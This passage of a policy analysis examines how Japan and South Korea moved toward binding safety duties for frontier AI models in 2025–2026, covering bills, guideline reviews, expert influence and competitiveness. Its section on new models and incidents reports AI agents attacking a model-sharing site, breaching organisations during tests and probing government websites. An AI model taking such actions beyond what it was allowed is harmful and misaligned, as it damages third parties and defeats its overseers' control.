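Companies that build products on someone else's model would mostly avoid the new duties. The group thought it sensible for the original provider to make the model safe, and urged caution about imposing the same duties on businesses that only add the model to a product. For example, a hotel chain that uses a foreign developer's chatbot to answer guests would not have to repeat the developer's tests of whether the chatbot will help with weapons.

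### What happens next

The government plans to hold a public consultation and submit the bill to the Diet's 2027 ordinary session. VOV reported that the government would first work out the details and negotiate them with the ruling coalition parties. No later step had been found by the end of November 2026.

The consultation would give safety researchers and civic groups their first open, formal chance to comment on this bill. It would come after the group had chosen the risks, the type of company and the form of the penalties. Comments would probably have more effect on the undecided points: the performance threshold, the number of users, the reporting deadline, J-AISI's powers and the content of the guidelines.

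Another panel will deal with compensation. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* reports that its 12 experts first met on 24 November to discuss questions such as who is responsible when an AI agent buys something its user did not want. Shishido also chairs this panel, and Shiozaki spoke at its first meeting. The panel aims to report as early as June 2027, which may be too late to affect the safety bill.

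### The separate review of the business guidelines

Most AI risks would stay outside the new duties, so the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business would still matter. The communications and economy ministries are updating the ten pages of an annex that describe the risks of AI. They gave the task to a nine-person working group, which met on 31 August, 28 September and 26 October 2026.

日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reports that officials did not publish their explanatory papers for any of the working group's three meetings. The published minutes record that members held a discussion, but not what anyone said. The group's rules make openness the norm but allow exceptions, for instance when publication might harm someone's interests or the chair thinks secrecy is necessary. The page where the papers should appear includes no reason for withholding them.

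The legal review group's records are incomplete, but they include its members' main arguments and several company papers. For the guidelines, outsiders can see only that the members moved from a list of risks to a way of classifying them. If a member asked for a section on loss of control and the final text contained one, outsiders could not tell whether the request led to the section.

The group's members again come mostly from business. Six of the nine are from SoftBank, Rakuten, the health technology company Ubie, the insurer Tokio Marine, the robot maker ugo and the consultancy Deloitte Tohmatsu. The chair, Hiroshi Nakagawa, is an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo. The other two are a lawyer from a deep learning association and the secretary-general of an organisation concerned with technology for older people. J-AISI helps the two ministries run the meetings.

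The existing annex has more than 20 headings, ranging from false answers and leaks of confidential data to energy use and harm to democracy. In March 2026 the ministries added risks from AI agents and robots, including unintended autonomous actions, systems too complex to control easily, and the generation of malicious code. The communications ministry later acknowledged that these additions were basic and did not fit well into the older structure. Its plans for the next version include limiting agents' permissions and stopping agents that behave abnormally, with separate advice for developers, providers and users.

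These measures overlap with the legal review group's concern about unexpected behaviour, but they would be voluntary for companies. The ministries also say in the annex that a risk alone is not a reason to stop developing or using AI, and encourage companies to weigh it against the benefits.

The ministries intend to publish the update in late March 2027. Earlier that month they will submit it to the AI Network Society Promotion Council, an advisory body at the communications ministry. ALIGN's chair, Koichi Takahashi, appears to have sat on this council in December 2024. If he is still a member, at least one outside safety expert will see the new list of risks before the public does, though probably too late to change how the working group has organised it.

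## Did catastrophic-risk concerns gain or lose ground, and what moved them?

Concern about catastrophic risk has gained ground in Japan since 2023, but not steadily. Officials raised the possibility of a law for developers of large models in May 2024, dropped it by February 2025 and returned to it in the autumn of 2026. South Korea's parliament passed a safety duty for the largest models in December 2024, and the law has not been strengthened since. New AI models are the most likely reason for the timing of Japan's latest change, although parts of its design predate them.

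### What the official texts name

The table compares Japan's and South Korea's main texts on AI risk. For South Korea's Act, decree and draft notice, it covers only the safety rules for high-performance AI.

| Text | Weapons or terrorism | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Duty on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: list of AI issues, May 2023 | Not in a later official recap | Yes | Not in the recap | None |
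| Japan: AI Strategy Team paper, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | As a warning from some academics | None, but raises a possible law for large-model developers |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, December 2024 | No | No | No | Manage the risks of the largest models |
| Japan: panels' interim report, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for AGI | None |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act, May 2025 | No | No, only "crime" | No | Cooperate with the state, without penalties |
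| South Korea: enforcement decree, January 2026 | No | No | No | Sets the conditions for the Act's duty |
| Japan: second AI Basic Plan, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, including autonomous ones | No | None, but promises a review of the Act |
| South Korea: Kim Sung-won's bill, August 2026 | No, only national security | Yes | Not in the sponsors' reasons | State management of dangerous models, if passed |
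| South Korea: draft notice, August 2026 | Not in its definition of risk | Not in its definition of risk | Not clearly | Report safety accidents by fixed deadlines |
| Japan: legal review group's outline, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | "Unexpected behaviour" | Safety measures and reports, if passed |

Japanese officials had recognised the danger of AI misuse well before 2026. The AI Strategy Team's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a government paper on how to regulate AI, lists the use of AI in weapons, more sophisticated terrorism, and more frequent and skilful cyberattacks. But the government had decided in 2023 to discuss national security separately, partly because it needed to protect sensitive information. The panels behind the 2025 law also left these dangers to the security ministries. In 2026 officials proposed making companies responsible for preventing some of these harms.

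Loss of control took longer to become a subject for regulation. In 2024 the AI Strategy Team put it under "other risks", together with job losses and the concentration of data and profits in a few developers. It wrote that some academics warned of AI that might ignore instructions or attack people. The 2025 panels included loss of control of AGI in their chart but found no law that dealt with it, and the AI Promotion Act left it out. The Cabinet Office's 2025 outline of the guideline under that Act was organised around general principles such as safety, fairness and security.

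The subject returned in the voluntary business guidelines of March 2026, which mention unintended autonomous actions. It was missing again from the risk and governance passages of the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), where the closest wording is "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions". Four months later, the legal review group listed unexpected AI behaviour, alongside cyberattacks and terrorism, as a reason for binding duties.

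Concerns about both kinds of risk therefore gained ground in Japan, but concerns about misuse did so earlier and to a greater extent. "Unexpected behaviour" is also narrower than loss of control, since it might not cover a model that resists shutdown if nothing goes wrong outside the laboratory.

South Korea's binding rules don't mention cyberattacks or loss of control by name, although their general wording could cover both. Security and cyberattacks have become more prominent in bills and official speeches in 2026. Loss of control has gained less attention, although the new task force on superintelligence could take it up.

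### Did outside experts persuade the governments?

The 2024 paper's mention of academics who warned about loss of control is the best evidence that such warnings reached Japanese officials. The AI Strategy Team did not name the academics or link their warning to a proposed rule. Koichi Takahashi, ALIGN's chair, published an article that year raising concerns that match the review group's later list quite closely. But many people abroad were giving the same warnings, and no record connects his article to the 2026 outline.

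The hearings suggest that researchers did not persuade the government directly, since the review group invited only companies and officials had drafted the main duties before anyone spoke. Researchers had also been warning about these dangers since at least 2024, so their arguments alone do not easily explain why the government rejected binding duties in 2025 and proposed them a year later.

The evidence of influence is stronger for legal experts. In February 2024, five volunteers from a Liberal Democratic Party working group wrote a fairly specific outline of a law for frontier models. They were the professor Naoto Ikegai and four lawyers, including Jun Okada and Keiji Tonomura. In 2026, Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura joined the legal review group, which then proposed duties for providers of the most capable AI. The government moved toward the volunteers' 2024 proposal.

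Still, the three also sat on the panels that approved the light approach in February 2025. The Cabinet Office may have chosen them for the new group because officials already wanted a stricter law and needed people who knew how to write one. The minutes don't name speakers, so we can't tell what any of the three argued. Their expertise is in law rather than in how advanced AI systems fail. Their 2024 outline opened with what Europe, the United States and China were doing about frontier models.

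South Korea offers less evidence. Its lawmakers and ministry heard from digital-rights groups and companies, but no published account credits a safety researcher with the duty for the largest models or with the security bills of 2026.

### Did new models and incidents force the issue?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. In a draft of its revised Basic Plan, published on 19 June, Japan's government warned of a growing danger of cyberattacks using AI. Jiji Press reported that officials had Mythos in mind. In the final plan, the government described AI agents that could find a weakness, work out an attack and revise it by themselves. It promised to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act because of risks from "highly capable frontier AI".

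Some press accounts overstate Mythos's role in the plan's revision. Jiji Press wrote in July that the accelerated revision followed advances such as Mythos, and Asia Today reported that faster-than-expected progress had led the government to revise the plan after about half a year. But on 19 December 2025, four days before the cabinet adopted the first plan, Prime Minister Takaichi had already asked for a fuller one by the summer, according to a Cabinet Office paper from April 2026. The paper also lists three meetings on strengthening J-AISI between 18 February and 30 March.

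The government was therefore already revising the plan and strengthening J-AISI before Anthropic announced Mythos. The model more likely changed how the plan addressed cyberattacks and made officials more willing to reopen the Act. The ruling party's call for penalties that April is hard to attribute to Mythos, because it was based on concerns about deepfakes and copyright.

Several incidents followed in the summer. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, a swarm of its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of that month that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

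These disclosures came too late to explain why Japan decided to review its law, because the cabinet approved the plan promising the review on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face made the attack public. But the incidents might explain why the review covered unexpected behaviour. The July plan's main example of an autonomous danger was a cyberattack, whereas in October officials justified the review partly by the danger of AI behaving unexpectedly. A summary of Kyodo's report also illustrated the November draft with a break-in at another company's servers, which resembles the summer's incidents.

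The timing is consistent with the incidents having influenced officials, but the evidence is circumstantial. The review group's outline refers to worries that have grown since the start of 2026, and 日本時事新聞's detailed summary of it mentions no particular incident. The business guidelines had already added unintended autonomous actions in March, before any of these disclosures. Officials may have been moving towards the subject anyway, with the incidents giving them a concrete reason to include it.

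In South Korea, Kim Sung-won introduced his bill on dangerous models on 3 August, days after Anthropic's disclosure. He probably began work on it earlier, so Mythos is a more likely influence than the July incidents. The vice-chair of the presidential committee also cited Mythos that month. Neither Mythos nor the July incidents has visibly changed the ministry's rules. The five amendments the ministry presented in March predate Mythos, and its draft notice on safety duties still defines risk in general terms.

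Incidents can also draw attention away from catastrophic risk. Lee writes that in January 2026 Grok, a model from the American company xAI, could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. South Korea's Act would have required a label on such images and allowed a small fine for leaving it off, but would not have protected the people in them. A lawmaker who wants to help them will work on deepfakes, which have little to do with dangerous model abilities.

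### Did Japan and South Korea copy foreign rules?

Foreign influence is easiest to document in South Korea, where the ministry cited foreign thresholds when it set its own. It chose the higher figure and added a test for serious risk, so copying does not explain the whole rule.

Japan's review group also cited foreign laws, arguing in its November outline that the EU and California already put duties on companies that develop or provide AI. But both can fine a company for breaking a safety rule, whereas Japan's planned penalties are only indirect.

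Foreign law may also explain why Japan changed direction twice. Hiroki Habuka, a Kyoto professor and former official, described the first change in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*. In early 2024, he wrote, Japan was moving with its allies towards rules for large models. By early 2025, President Trump had revoked the US executive order on AI, and European leaders worried that their own law would hold back innovation. Japan's panels then recommended a light-touch law.

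The May 2024 paper said only that the government could consider whether a law was needed, though Habuka wrote that it had recommended new regulation. He also gave domestic reasons for the retreat. The LDP had lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made an ambitious bill harder to pass, and nobody had a reliable way to measure the safety of advanced models. The industry's surprise at DeepSeek in January 2025 made little difference, because the panels had already rejected rules based only on a model's size.

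Foreign laws gave Japanese officials examples to work from, but something else probably made them act when they did. The European and Californian laws both predate Japan's first Basic Plan of December 2025, which added no duties for companies. Officials began designing such duties only in the autumn of 2026.

### Did Japan want early access to foreign models?

Japan depends on foreign companies for the most capable models, so its officials have a practical reason to build a stronger safety institute. Asia Today reported that, under the June draft, J-AISI would work more closely with developers and foreign governments to gain access to the latest models. In the final plan, the government also said it would use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its critical systems. Using such a model before attackers do gives defenders time to fix the flaws they find.

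This explains the investment in J-AISI better than it explains the planned duties. A government that wants Anthropic or OpenAI to share an unreleased model has a reason not to threaten them with penalties. The review group did not list early access among its reasons for a law, and the reports it proposed would usually come after release, because they are mostly about serious harm or a concrete risk of it.

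But the two aims may be connected. The group complained that some companies had refused to cooperate with government investigations, so officials may want legal powers for when friendly requests fail. The plan's call for closer ties with foreign developers is also in tension with its warning against depending too much on any one country or company.

In South Korea, Anthropic met with the vice science minister about a month after announcing Mythos. The timing would fit a wish for access to the model. No record links the meeting to a later change in the Korean rules.

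The dates suggest that Mythos gave Japan a reason to act in 2026, and that officials then drew on ideas they already had. In 2024 the AI Strategy Team discussed covering foreign providers, putting the basic duties in a law, and letting a body such as J-AISI work out the details with companies. The 2026 proposal includes all three in some form, although the government has not settled how much of the detail J-AISI will write. Foreign laws made the duties easier to defend. The claim that independent safety experts caused the change has the least evidence.

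### Did competitiveness push safety to the margin?

Some critics think both governments cared so much about competing in AI that they gave safety little priority. Min argued this about South Korea in 2025, objecting to the law's narrow scope and the delayed fines. By his account, official documents described the planned grace period as having the same effect as a regulatory moratorium. He also objected when the government renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, which he saw as a shift from oversight to economic growth.

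Lawmakers have given this reading some support by advertising, according to Lee, that 80 to 90 per cent of the Act concerns promotion rather than restriction. For catastrophic risk, the strongest evidence is that when the law took effect, officials knew of no model anywhere that met the conditions for the safety duties.

Mok, by contrast, complains that South Korea regulated too early and too eagerly. He cites a Startup Alliance survey in which 98 per cent of 101 local AI start-ups had no system for complying with the Act. The ministry can also take up to 60 days to confirm whether a product counts as high-impact AI, which could delay its launch. Mok compares the law with a 2009 rule that made websites collect users' real names. Hackers later stole millions of these records, and the Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012.

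Min and Mok could both be right, because they are mostly discussing different companies. A start-up selling software for loan decisions may face confusing paperwork under the rules for high-impact AI, but it will almost certainly never train a model with 10^26 operations. The Act can therefore burden small firms while requiring very little of the developers whose models might help someone build a weapon. The government could reduce the start-ups' paperwork without weakening the duties for those developers.

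Competitiveness doesn't explain everything in South Korea, though, since a parliament that cared only about growth had no need to include a safety duty for the largest models. According to Lee, at least one lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029. The government rejected the delay and began applying the law on time, although it suspended the fines.

The reading fits Japan in 2025 well. The official English outline of the Act, published by Japanese Law Translation, gives two reasons for the law: Japan lagged behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens were concerned about AI. The government responded to both with promotion and voluntary cooperation.

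The view that worry about competitiveness kept safety duties out of the law fits 2026 less well. In the July plan, the government reported that Japan had fallen further behind growing countries in AI use and private investment by 2025. On that view, officials should then have been even less willing to impose duties, but they began drafting them a few months later. Worry about competitiveness seems to have limited the proposal's scope and penalties without preventing it.

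### Did the light laws prepare the way for stricter ones?

Another reading is that a light law can be a useful first step, because it creates offices, plans and review procedures that a government can use later, when it has better evidence or more political support. Japan's leaders suggested something like this at the time. The official summary of the panels' February 2025 report said the government should keep studying the rules needed for future risks. According to Habuka, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told the Diet that the planned law would let the government give guidance first and take stronger measures if that failed.

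The Act itself then provided much of what was needed to revise it, beginning with its review clause. 日本時事新聞 traces the legal review group to an expert panel that the government set up under Article 28 and a related cabinet order. The investigations under Article 16 also gave officials evidence that voluntary requests did not always work.

Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo reviewed Japan's approach to AI in the journal *Risk Sciences*. KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* summarised their review on 19 October 2026, nine days before the legal review group first met. They argue that Japan saw the harm of not using AI as its most urgent problem, because its population is ageing and it has too few workers. They also think voluntary rules can be effective there, because companies care about their reputations and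 are used to following informal advice from ministries.

Wang and Yokoyama warn that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare events with very large impacts. A company's good record on everyday problems is little evidence that it would prevent a disaster that has never happened. They add that a law built around promotion may make later regulation harder, but that the government can adjust through the yearly revision of the Basic Plan without amending the law.

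The revised plan gave the government a way to respond, but it led to a review of the Act rather than taking the place of one. This is some evidence that the promotional law has not locked Japan in. The worry about later regulation may still prove right, because the review group kept promotion as the general rule and treated binding duties as an exception. The Diet could also weaken or reject the bill.

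Habuka's 2025 defence of the light approach has held up less well. He argued that relying on existing laws was reasonable because AI mostly makes existing dangers larger. The review group now says that some AI risks are unknown or could cause harm on a scale that current law does not address. But Habuka also warned that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information may be criticised for what they disclose, while those that refuse face no scrutiny. The refusals the group reported in 2026 suggest his concern was justified.

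Japan may not have needed to pass the light law first. It set up J-AISI in February 2024, more than a year before the Act passed, and officials discussed a law for large-model developers in May 2024. The Diet might have adopted some duties in 2025 if the government had proposed them. Even if the Act made today's bill easier to write, Japan had no binding rules for the most capable models in the meantime.

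This reading should be easier to support in South Korea, because its Act created stronger powers. The ministry can investigate companies and order corrections, and the government can lower the computation threshold by decree. By late November 2026, the government had not used these powers to tighten the safety duties. Its proposal to base those duties on "actual risk" could make them stronger or weaker.

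Lee recommends phasing in enforcement and raising penalties instead of extending the grace period beyond January 2027. If the ministry followed that advice and adopted independent tests for dangerous abilities, South Korea would be a good example of a light law becoming stricter. If it extended the grace period and dropped the computation threshold without adding such tests, Min's reading would fit better.
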